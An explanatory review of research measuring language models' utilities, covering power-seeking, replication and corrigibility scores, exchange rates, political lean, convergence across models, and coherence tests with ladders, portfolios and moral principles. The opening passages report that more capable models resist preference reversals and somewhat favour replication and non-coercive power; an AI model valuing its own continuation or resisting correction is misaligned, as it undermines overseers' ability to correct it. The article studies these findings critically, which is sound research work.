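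The researchers tested for power-seeking by scoring each outcome by how much power it would give an AI, then correlating the scores with the utilities. More capable models disfavoured coercive power more strongly. For non-coercive power the correlation was positive, with no clear trend (it was low according to the paper's main text and moderately high according to its appendix). A positive correlation is hard to interpret, because the list includes outcomes such as "You receive $500,000" and "You become the Chief Technology Officer of Google", which many people would also rank highly. The researchers also scored outcomes in which the AI replicates, giving higher scores for more replication and for copies more like the original. These scores correlated moderately with the utilities.

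The last of these tests concerned corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people change it. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured whether the model gave lower utility to reversals between outcomes that it currently values very differently. More capable models showed this pattern more strongly, and the corrigibility score had a correlation of −0.64 with MMLU. This could be attachment to current preferences, but it could also be ordinary judgment, since a future AI that prefers an asteroid strike to a kayak is more worrying than one that prefers a mug to a kayak. The researchers say the result doesn't indicate that present models actively resist being changed.

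### US politics

To study political preferences, the researchers used 150 proposals for US policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty. They fitted utilities for a range of models, and for more than 30 politicians and party averages as simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which lists of numbers differ most, to reduce each list of 150 utilities to a point on a plot. The first direction accounted for 74.0% of the variation and clearly separated left from right. Most of the language models sat close together on the left.

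The map shows that the models resemble each other more than the simulated politicians do. How far left the models lean is less certain, because a model told to be Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump may exaggerate the differences between the two men. Earlier studies using other methods also found left-leaning answers, so the models probably do lean left.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found a similarly narrow range of values outside US politics. It compared the default answers of 21 models with people's preferences in several countries. People within each country varied widely, while the models' answers mostly favoured secular and self-expressive values. This held in every language except Hindi, where some models switched to more traditional values.

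### Rewriting the utilities

Could developers replace these values? Mazeika and colleagues tried to give Llama 3.1 8B the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to deliberate on a public question. They simulated the assembly. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens, with an age, occupation, income and other details drawn from US census data and a party chosen at random. The share of votes for the first option, p, became the training target. The loss was

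−p ln P(first) − (1 − p) ln P(second),

where P is the probability the smaller model gives to each answer. As in pre-training, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target frequencies. A second term penalised changes to the model's hidden states on ordinary text, so that it would keep its other abilities.

After two passes of fine-tuning on 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 test questions, up from 73.2%. It also moved away from the cluster on the political map. So a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can substantially change the choices researchers use to infer a model's utilities.

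Generalisation is harder to judge because the test mostly measured new combinations of familiar outcomes. The questions were pairs drawn from 373 outcomes, and the average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. The shift on the political map is better evidence of generalisation if few of the proposals on the map were among the 373 outcomes.

The target also has little to do with public opinion. No citizen took part, and the simulated ones voted without deliberating. Six votes are also too few to reliably reflect a population's preference. If 60% of a population favours an option, six randomly chosen members will vote against it 18% of the time and tie 28% of the time. The researchers call the method a proof of concept and warn against treating the simulation as a substitute for people. They showed that one language model can learn another's answers to questions about what six Americans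 would choose.

### Utility convergence

To compare two models, Mazeika and colleagues treat each one's utilities as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per outcome, and calculate the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / √(Σ uᵢ² · Σ vᵢ²).

The cosine similarity of two lists of utilities is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For three outcomes, utilities of (1, 0, −1) and (0.8, 0.1, −0.9) have a similarity of 0.99, while (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) have a similarity of 0.5.

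Across 21 models from several companies, utilities became substantially more similar as MMLU scores rose, which the researchers call utility convergence. They also grouped each model with the four closest to it in ability and calculated how much the utilities varied within the group. This spread had a correlation of −0.976 with MMLU. Neighbouring groups share most of their members, which smooths the trend and makes the correlation look stronger than it would for separate groups, but the spread clearly falls as scores rise.

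Some of the convergence must come from better measurement. Let R be the correlation between two separate measurements of the same model's utilities. Two models whose true utilities have a correlation of r will then show one of about

r × √(R₁R₂).

If two small models had identical rankings but an R of only 0.5, their measured similarity would be 0.5. Raising R to 0.95 would raise the similarity to 0.95 without any change in either model's values. Models that understand the sentences will also agree that an asteroid strike is worse than a kayak, whatever their politics. The cluster on policy proposals is more informative because people who fully understand those proposals still disagree about them.

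### Pre-training text and the other suspects

Mazeika and colleagues offer the pre-training explanation as a hypothesis. They reason that large models tend to converge on similar internal descriptions of the world, and that the models' evaluations may converge too. But their main experiments used only chat models, so the results can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training.

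Other work gives the hypothesis some support. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal representations of seven base models for five categories of moral concern from a psychological theory. All seven models represented the five categories in distinguishable ways, and the effects of post-training differed between model families. However, distinguishing moral concerns does not show that a model ranks outcomes by them. The swap of instruction data by Itzhak and colleagues and the planted stories of Tice and colleagues also suggest that pre-training is a source of leanings, but neither study measured convergence.

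The exchange rates fit poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis. Americans wrote a disproportionate share of the training text, yet GPT-4o's choices ranked American lives last. GPT-4o mini leaned the other way in an audit by Kerche and colleagues, which Trhlik and colleagues re-examined. Across 20.3 million comparisons of places on objective and subjective traits, it systematically favoured richer, Western places. Web text could still explain both results, since travel writing praises rich countries and charities appeal for help to save lives in poor ones. In that case, the models would have inherited habits tied to types of text rather than a general valuation of countries.

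Companies also use similar post-training methods, and these seem to make models' writing more alike. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared how two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, answered 100 open-ended prompts at successive stages of post-training. The answers were already very similar after instruction tuning. In controlled experiments, tuning reinforced only patterns that fitted what a model already tended to produce, which suggests that the similarity was latent in the base models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that, in the same two families, the content of different models' answers continued to converge during preference training. Together, the studies suggest that pre-training supplies the common tendencies and post-training strengthens them. However, both measured the similarity of texts, and two models can write similar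 essays while ranking outcomes differently.

A third possibility is that models learn from one another. Developers often use a stronger model to write example answers for a weaker one, and some instruction data, such as ShareGPT, consists of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In the simulated assembly experiment, about 10,000 questions answered by one Llama model were enough to change another's choices, so values could spread this way. It is unknown whether this explains the convergence between different companies' models. It is also hard to separate from the original hypothesis, because recent web text contains a great deal of AI writing, which models learn from in pre-training.

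Finally, every model answered the same questions in the same format, so some of the agreement may be a shared reaction to the prompt. Trhlik and colleagues found such a reaction when they asked models questions such as which of two countries had better "vibes" or cooler people. Compared with their average across settings, all five models leaned further towards the Global North when the question stood alone and further towards the Global South when they were writing a video script. A study that used only the bare question would have counted part of the shift towards the Global North as a shared value.

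### An experiment to separate the causes

Separating these causes would require training models that differ in one respect at a time. Researchers could pre-train base models on two corpora that don't overlap, both collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 so that they contain little AI writing. They could then tune copies of each on answers written either by people or by an existing assistant, and give half of the copies preference training. Using three random seeds for each of the eight combinations would produce 24 models.

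The researchers would measure every model's utilities twice, with several prompts and settings, and correct the similarities between models for measurement error. If pre-training text drives convergence, models that share a corpus should agree much more than models that don't. If imitating the assistant drives it, models tuned on the assistant's answers should resemble the assistant and each other, whatever their corpus. If preference training adds to convergence, the copies that received it should become more similar. Agreement that disappears when the prompt changes would be an effect of the prompt. Two corpora may still express mostly the same values, so the researchers should make them differ on at least one contested subject, for example by drawing one mostly from conservative sources and the other mostly from liberal ones.

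Training 24 models large enough to have coherent preferences would be expensive. Researchers could start more cheaply by fitting utilities to the saved versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from before and after each stage of post-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, but researchers can show them a few completed examples and measure the probabilities they assign to "A" and "B". If the base models' utilities already agree on the 150 policy proposals, post-training can't be the main cause of the political cluster. If they agree only after instruction tuning, the cause would still be unclear, because tuning may also make an existing agreement easier to measure.

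## Do the preferences stay coherent under harder tests?

Exchange rates and comparisons between models mean little unless a model's utilities stay much the same when the question changes slightly. The original test of coherence could easily miss shifts in utilities, because it used new pairs of the same 500 outcomes, and in many random pairs one outcome is obviously better. Later researchers made the options more alike, moved them around, added a third option or asked about moral principles. Models pass some of these tests almost perfectly and fail others badly.

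### Making an outcome slightly better

Ajayi and colleagues built a test for language models on an idea from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris. They should also prefer the Rome holiday with a better hotel to the one in Paris. If they choose Paris instead, their preferences form a cycle: they prefer the better Rome trip to the plain one, the plain one to Paris, and Paris to the better Rome trip.

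The researchers selected outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list with a feature that can get gradually stronger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. The steps had to vary in quality, not quantity, so a ladder could run from a poor generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders by choosing between every pair of steps, judging whether each step changed only the intended feature, and sorting all seven steps from worst to best. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks. The second check was lenient because inconclusive results counted as passes. It clearly approved only nine of the 146 ladders and was inconclusive for 115.

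Each model then compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes. The researchers asked about each pair 20 times at temperature 0, ten times in each order, which comes to about 420,000 replies per model. For one ladder and one fixed outcome, the result is a curve of seven win rates, the shares of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. The curve passes if it never falls:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

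These two curves, adapted from an example in the paper, differ only at the fifth step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

In the second curve, the model chose the fourth version in 10 of 20 trials and the better fifth version in only 9, and a drop of even one reply makes a curve fail. Each model produces 3,000 curves, one for each pairing of 100 ladders with 30 fixed outcomes, and its strict monotonicity is the share of those curves that pass.

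When models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of their curves passed:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
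| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GLM-4.5, base model | 10.1% | – |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models follow the order of the steps when comparing them with each other, but not when comparing each step with something else. They consider this incoherent because a model's choices against outside outcomes contradict its choices within the ladder. A milder reading is that the difference between two steps is harder to detect when they appear separately. A model can look for the difference when it sees both steps together, but has to place a step on a general scale when it sees only one. Similarly, someone walking straight from a room at 20 degrees to one at 21 can tell that the second is warmer, but might misjudge them if the visits were an hour apart.

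### Is the test too strict?

A curve fails if even one of its six steps goes the wrong way. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of them went the right way. The choices within ladders look no better under equally strict scoring, with models answering every question about a ladder correctly in only 817 of 1,500 cases (54%). So the contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% comes partly from the scoring, though not for every model. GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 70 of the 100 ladders completely right but passed only 41.3% of its curves.

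Chance could also produce dips, but it can't explain most of these. If the 20 replies at each step varied independently, a model with the true probabilities in the passing curve above would show win rates that rise without a dip only about 40% of the time, even though its preferences are perfectly ordered. (Coin tosses would pass about 0.2% of the time.) At temperature 0, though, repeated replies to one prompt hardly vary, so most of the dips must come from the model's reaction to particular sentences. They would probably recur if someone repeated the test, which makes them more like systematic error than noise. They may still be unimportant, because at temperature 0 a tiny difference in score can reverse every reply.

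To find out whether the steps influenced the choices at all, Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs for each ladder:

P(ladder outcome chosen) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c).

Here t is the step, γ_c measures how hard the fixed outcome c is to beat, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. They used the formula to predict the other 20% of the pairs. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time on average. With the step numbers shuffled, the figure was 66.4%. The improvement was statistically significant for 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model.

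The researchers conclude that models respond to the steps without ordering them fully. This rules out noise as the only cause of the curves. But a model with well-ordered preferences and a few quirks in how it reads sentences would also be predictable, so the result doesn't show that the dips are serious. The prediction test also doesn't check direction, since a model that ranked every ladder in reverse would be just as easy to predict.

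The base model passed the prediction test on 99% of ladders, but only 10.1% of its curves were in order. An appendix attributes this to a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with the 87.4% of the model's curves that passed a one-sided test for a rising trend. The scoring may be responsible. The researchers scored this model by its token probabilities, and if those went directly into the curves, a dip from 0.500 to 0.499 would count as a failure. The paper defines a measure that would help here, which counts only reversals too large to be due to chance, but reports no values for it.

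The test is too lenient on flat curves, which pass because they never fall. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 0.5 at every step and a perfect score. Flat curves can be reasonable, since no improvement to a generator should make it preferable to saving many lives, but they don't show whether the model noticed the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which has the highest score, passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% of all its curves rose significantly, so at least 22% passed without a clear rise.

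### Size, reasoning and contested subjects

Larger models didn't do consistently better. Among the three GPT-5.4 models, the middle one had the most curves in order, with and without reasoning. Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, matched the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, may make the small model's choices more coherent than the larger model's. If so, comparing sizes within a family isn't a clean test of scale. Zhou and Ackerman's fits to newer models also showed no clear advantage for larger models.

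Reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, with the largest gain in the smallest model. It raised the scores of Opus and Nemotron only slightly and lowered GLM-4.5's score by almost nine points. Some of the gain in the GPT-5.4 models may come from flatter curves, because the share of curves with a significant rise fell in all three.

The scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 38% of curves on personal freedom and 40% on religion, compared with 68% on life and species. With reasoning, they passed 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajayi and colleagues argue that general imprecision would affect all subjects equally. They suggest that the models faithfully reproduce their training text, in which people disagree about religion and freedom much more than about saving lives.

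A next-token predictor could well behave like this. Suppose one step of a ladder describes a law protecting religious schools and the next describes a slightly stronger law. If the first description resembles what supporters write and the second resembles what critics write, a model that reproduces each group's judgments might rate the stronger law lower, even if each group is consistent.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The religion result comes from one ladder and the personal freedom result from three, so a few awkward sentences could account for both. Some people may also think stronger versions of a contested good are worse, even if GPT-5.5 approved their order. And disagreement doesn't always lead to low scores, since GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning passed 86% of its curves on global politics. For a better test, researchers could measure how divided published opinion is on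 each of the 29 US politics ladders and check whether the most divisive ones have the most dips.

### Softmax as a random utility model

Ladders depend on somebody's judgment of what makes an outcome better. Investments avoid this problem, because an option with a higher expected return and a lower risk is better by almost any standard. Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster used them in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where they also show that the softmax function is itself a random utility model. Take each token's score u, add a random shock ε multiplied by the temperature τ, and choose the token with the highest total:

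Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ.

If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a shock below ε is exp(−e^(−ε)), this procedure selects each token exactly as often as softmax does. To see why, fix the shock ε of token i. Another token j loses to it with probability exp(−e^(−ε)·e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ)). Multiplying these probabilities for all the other tokens, averaging over ε and writing t for e^(−ε) gives

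P(i) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σⱼ e^((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ).

The sum includes i itself, and 1/K is the softmax formula. Mazeika and colleagues' model has the same structure, except that its shocks follow bell curves and researchers must estimate the utilities from choices. Researchers can read the scores directly from an open language model.

The result holds for any scores, so on its own it is uninformative about a model's preferences. Preferences also can't form a cycle within a single prompt, because each option's score is a number. A real test has to check whether an option keeps the same utility across several prompts.

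### Six tests with investments

Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1, choices between portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. Six indices, each with a maximum of 1, measure whether the choices meet conditions from economic theory:

| Condition | What it requires | Scores |
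|---|---|---|
| completeness | the model answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| monotonicity | a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely to win | 1.000 for all |
| continuity | a gradual change from a worse to a better portfolio passes through a tie | 1.000 for all |
| transitivity | choices among three portfolios don't form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| reflexivity | two identical portfolios are equally likely to win | 0.000–0.836 |
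| independence of irrelevant alternatives | adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

"Completeness" is much weaker here than in decision theory, because it measures only whether a model picks a letter.

The transitivity index counts only sets of three in which the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so random choices would score 0.5. Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95, so cycles were rare. (The text of the paper gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table gives 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5.) Two numbers describe each portfolio, which makes consistency easier than with 500 varied sentences. The researchers also averaged over the two orders of the options before looking for cycles.

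Without that averaging, the position of an option can matter a great deal. Seven models scored below 0.02 on reflexivity, which means that they chose the same letter about 99% of the time when the two portfolios were identical. This does no harm by itself, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. It does matter when two different portfolios are nearly as good as each other. For the seven open models, the researchers counted how often swapping the order failed to change the letter:

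- never, in 1,260 comparisons, when one portfolio was better in both respects
- in 14% of comparisons when one offered a higher return at a higher risk
- in 42% when the two had been matched to be about equally attractive

These figures support Mazeika and colleagues' view that order effects mostly appear when a model is close to indifferent. They also show that a model's sampled answer to a hard choice is a poor guide to its preference, because the answer may depend on how the options were laid out.

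### A third option that nobody should want

If someone prefers fish to chicken, learning that the restaurant also serves burnt toast shouldn't change that preference. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. Softmax guarantees it as long as the scores stay the same, but adding a third portfolio changes the prompt, so the network calculates new scores.

The index for this condition is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between the first two options. A score of 0.5, about the average for both Claude models, means the odds change by a factor of three. If a model favours the first portfolio by 20 to one, dividing the odds by three lowers the probability of choosing that portfolio from 95% to 87%, and the model still favours it. At starting odds of two to one, the same change lowers the probability from 67% to 40%, which reverses the preference.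 Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength varies.

This is a problem for any method that depends on how strong the preferences are. The exchange rates between lives, for example, depend on the spacing of the fitted utilities. Changing the set of options could alter these rates considerably while leaving the ranking the same.

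### How much risk will a model accept?

Next, Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's choices with the utility function

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ².

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and β is positive for a chooser who dislikes risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. Their values of R are 464 and 1,369, so the riskier one is better only if β is below 4/905, or 0.0044. According to the estimates, Qwen should choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. An investor who lets a model decide may therefore get a different portfolio depending on which company made the model.

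Changing the wording can have a larger effect than changing the model. When the researchers presented the same portfolios in a compact list, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost neutral towards risk. Llama's β therefore changed by a factor of about 60, while the most and least cautious models differed by a factor of less than four under the original wording. The estimates for the other open models changed much less. Every estimate remained positive, so the finding that models avoid risk is more robust than any particular value of β.

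The effect of position grew with step-by-step reasoning in the four small models that the researchers asked to explain their choices, and in Qwen 3 8B it also switched to the other option. The increase remains after adjusting for the models' stronger response to returns. This differs from GPT-5.4's improvement on the ladders, but that test averaged over both orders, which hides most of any position effect. The four small models were also older or weaker than GPT-5.4.

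### Seven moral principles

Moral choices usually have no numbers for a model to compare, unlike portfolios, which have two. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models rank seven principles from a theory in moral psychology: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In each prompt, they described two violations in one sentence each and asked which was morally worse. They used six groups of examples, from the most to the least severe, and tested each group in two orders, making 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models.

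They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's first token and compared every set with three standards:

- Under the weak standard, a single ranking has to predict the more probable answer for every pair.
- Under the strict standard, the answers have to follow one ranking with a probability of at least 90% for every pair.
- Under the mixture standard, the model may hold several rankings and draw one of them at random for each choice.

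The mixture standard fits the idea that a network can play many characters, each with consistent values of its own. It still restricts the choices. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1.

If the probabilities for x over y, y over z and x over z are 1, 1 and 0.5, they meet the weak standard but break this rule. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 obey the rule but form a cycle, because x is more likely than not to beat y, y to beat z, and z to beat x.

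Of the 60 sets, 36 met the weak standard, eight the strict one and 13 the mixture standard. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in ten of its 12 sets and the strict one in six. Wasson and colleagues describe the structure as partial and unstable, but the 60% pass rate on the weak standard is far above chance. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹ possible sets of choices. Only 5,040 of these form a ranking, so random choices would pass 0.24% of the time. A single cycle in any of the 35 possible groups of three principles is enough for a set to fail.

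Swapping the order of the two sentences had a larger effect, changing the ranking or the cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one group, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst before the swap and as the second least bad after it. Unlike the studies of ladders and portfolios, this one tested each order separately, so a strong position effect could cause a ranking to fail when it would otherwise have passed. It could also make choices fail the mixture standard, even if every character the model plays has consistent values.

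### A ranking made by averaging

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models now met both the weak and the mixture standards, and their rankings were almost the same, with physical care first and loyalty last. None of these average rankings matched the ranking from any individual set. Gemini met the mixture standard on average but did not meet it in any of its 12 sets.

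A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | cycle |
| second order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | cycle |
| average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | ranking: x, y, z |

Both sets of choices contain a cycle and break the mixture rule, but their average does neither. Averaging also moves probabilities towards 0.5, where the mixture rule is easy to satisfy.

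Calling the average ranking an artifact, as the researchers do, may go too far, because averaging also removes errors. If position pushed a model's answers one way in half the trials and the other way in the rest, the average would be a better estimate of its underlying ranking than either half. The agreement between four companies' models, and with most people in an earlier study, also needs an explanation. The models may have been judging severity instead of principle. People had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty in every group, so a model that only judged severity would tend to put the same two principles at the ends of its ranking. But averaging doesn't guarantee a ranking. Llama 4's average choices had cycles in 11 of the 35 groups of three, slightly more than the nine or so expected from coin tosses.

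### Why the results differ

The studies change different things between one question and the next, and so they test different properties:

| Study | What changes | What should stay the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | the pairing of familiar outcomes | one utility per outcome | 92% of GPT-4o's new choices predicted |
| Ajayi and colleagues | one outcome gets slightly better | its win rate never falls | 59.5% of curves |
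| Buchanan and Foster | risk and return | the ranking | few cycles |
| Buchanan and Foster | a worse third option appears | the odds between the first two | large changes in most models |
| Wasson and colleagues | the order of two moral violations | the ranking or its cycles | changed in 26 of 30 cases |
| Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell | a neutral answer becomes available | the gaps between countries | gaps mostly disappear |

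The last row refers to *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which compared rating scales with and without a neutral answer. None of the other studies in the table tested this property, because they used forced choices, which leave almost no room for a tie. In the moral test, Gemini never assigned words such as "Both" or "Neither" a probability above 0.074%.

The same model can be highly accurate on random pairs and still make frequent errors on ladders. Suppose that utilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the wording of each pair shifts the model's score by a fixed amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs. The utilities would still predict about 93% of choices between random outcomes, because most differences in utility are much larger than these shifts. But if two neighbouring steps of a ladder differ in utility by only 0.2, and the model compares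 each with the same third outcome, the better step will get the lower score 32% of the time.

A broad ranking disturbed by wording and position fits most of the evidence. It explains why clear improvements in a portfolio always win and why position matters most near a tie. It is also consistent with finding few cycles in random sets of three outcomes and more among similar outcomes. It fits the moral choices less well. Grok's near-reversal and Llama 4's many cycles suggest that, for some models and subjects, wording and position affect choices more than the ranking does.

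### Training models to choose coherently

Fine-tuning might remove these faults. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the difference in score that the desired utility function implies, κ(Δμ − βΔR), where κ sets how decisive the model is. They then adjusted the weights to bring the model's actual difference closer to it. On new portfolios, a model trained towards a β of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and one trained towards 0.0045 had 0.00456. Both estimates are very close to their targets for practical purposes. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors put the targets just outside.

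The training also rewarded the models for ignoring position and irrelevant third options. Their reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99. Independence from a third option rose slightly in the nearly neutral model, from 0.92 to 0.95, but fell to 0.80 in the more cautious one. The more cautious model's preferences also formed cycles in five of 120 sets of three. Training can therefore correct position effects, at least for the type of question it used. Nobody has tested whether such a model would be equally cautious about insurance or medical treatment.

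A related project concerns utilities that a user supplies. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether models act on their own stated probabilities. In one prompt, a model estimates how likely a student is to drop out and decides whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, support has an expected cost of 100(1 − p) and holding back one of 1,000p. The two are equal at

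p = 100/(100 + 1,000) = 0.091,

so a model that puts the risk at 30% should offer support. If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be 0.909 and the same model should hold back.

A model may choose wrongly because it changes its estimate of the risk when it learns what is at stake, or because it keeps the estimate but picks the wrong action for it. To separate these errors, Yamin and colleagues first asked for a probability without mentioning costs, then presented the same evidence with costs in a new conversation. They used 200 cases from 20 datasets, five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision, such as insurance, betting and trading. The six small models they tested, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, often made both errors. According to earlier studies the researchers cite, frontier models are fairly but not perfectly coherent in this respect.

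Each training example paired the model's own earlier estimate with the action that follows from it. The examples did not correct the estimate, so a model could become coherent and still be wrong about the student. Training made the small models substantially more coherent, and the improvement carried over to subjects and descriptions that were not in the training data. This is better evidence of a general skill than the portfolio experiment offers, because the researchers excluded whole types of description from training. For example, a model might be trained on bets and trades and then tested on insurance decisions.

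A coherent chooser also has to recognise when a decision can't be made. Yamin and colleagues tested this by replacing one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, for example that the support takes about 45 minutes to arrange. Models trained on such cases learned to name the missing cost and decline to choose, but they became worse at decisions with complete information. The researchers therefore combined two models, one to check whether both costs are given and another to make the decision. This combination was the most accurate overall for five of the six models.

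All of these prompts state the costs or ask for them, so the models learn to apply someone else's utilities. The training doesn't show whether the models would also choose more consistently between outcomes such as a kayak and a new species.

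## Do stated preferences predict what a model does?

In most of the tests so far, the model answers by choosing a letter. Its ranking of outcomes matters outside these tests only if it also predicts what the model writes when its answer is unrestricted, and what it does when it has a task to finish or money to spend. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities, for example, would be a serious fault if it affected how the model sorted requests for medical aid, but would matter little if it affected only its answers to "A or B" questions.

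### Stated, revealed and role-played

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. A shopper may say she prefers vegetables but fill her trolley with frozen pizza. Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly a measure of stated preferences.

The distinction between stated and revealed preferences is less clear for language models, because their statements and choices are both text. Many researchers call a choice "revealed" if the model makes it in a detailed written dilemma, although the model is still only picking an option. A stricter usage reserves the word for behavior that involves giving something up or has a result, such as which files an agent opens or how well it writes an essay.

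If a role-play prompt says "You are Peter" and asks which of two women he likes, the model's answer is a guess about Peter. The assistant is also a character, so it is useful to ask whether it has the same leanings when someone asks its opinion as when it is working.

### From fitted utilities to free answers

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities predict a model's answers to open questions. They asked, for example, which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. They then counted how often the model named the option with the highest utility. This rate had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU scores and exceeded 60% in the largest models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 36.6%, and it fell to 30.0% after the researchers rewrote the model's utilities to match the simulated citizens' assembly.

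The right baseline for these figures is the probability of picking the best option at random. With k options this is 1/k, which is 50% for two, 33% for three and 10% for ten. A score of 36.6% would be below chance with two paintings, slightly above it with three and almost four times chance with ten. The baseline also affects the claim that the rewritten model "mostly" kept its utility maximisation. With five options, its lead over chance would have shrunk from 16.6 points to 10.0, a loss of 40%. With ten, the loss would be 25%.

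Even 1/k may be too low a baseline, because some paintings are far more famous than others. Suppose a model names the museum's best-known painting half the time because text about the museum mentions it most, and also favours it in forced choices for that reason. It would score 50% without using any ranking. A stricter test would be whether a model's own utilities predict its answers better than another model's utilities do, or better than a list of the most frequently mentioned paintings does.

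To act on a ranking of outcomes, a model must also value the means to them. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 small scenarios. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise he burns out. If promotion has a utility of 1 and burnout −1, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. More capable models had utilities closer to those expected (error and MMLU score had a correlation of −0.56), but not when the researchers used unrealistic odds. The models' utilities therefore seem to reflect likely consequences, though training on text that praises hard work could produce part of this pattern.

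### Principles and dilemmas

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific situations. They wrote 23 yes-or-no questions about principles, ten paraphrases of each, and short scenarios in which each option follows one of two competing principles. They measured deviation as the absolute difference between the share of paraphrases in which a model endorses a principle and the share of scenarios in which it follows that principle. The deviation averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity (0.617) and least on fairness (0.203).

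Small samples may account for part of this. With ten paraphrases and three scenarios, a model that answered everything by coin toss would have an average deviation of 0.27. In some pairs, the question and the scenario also test different things. One question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is about the model's beliefs about people, while in the matching scenarios the model has to choose a partner in the role of Peter or Kate. Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, but in the scenario the model has to call a nurse "she" or "he", with no neutral option.

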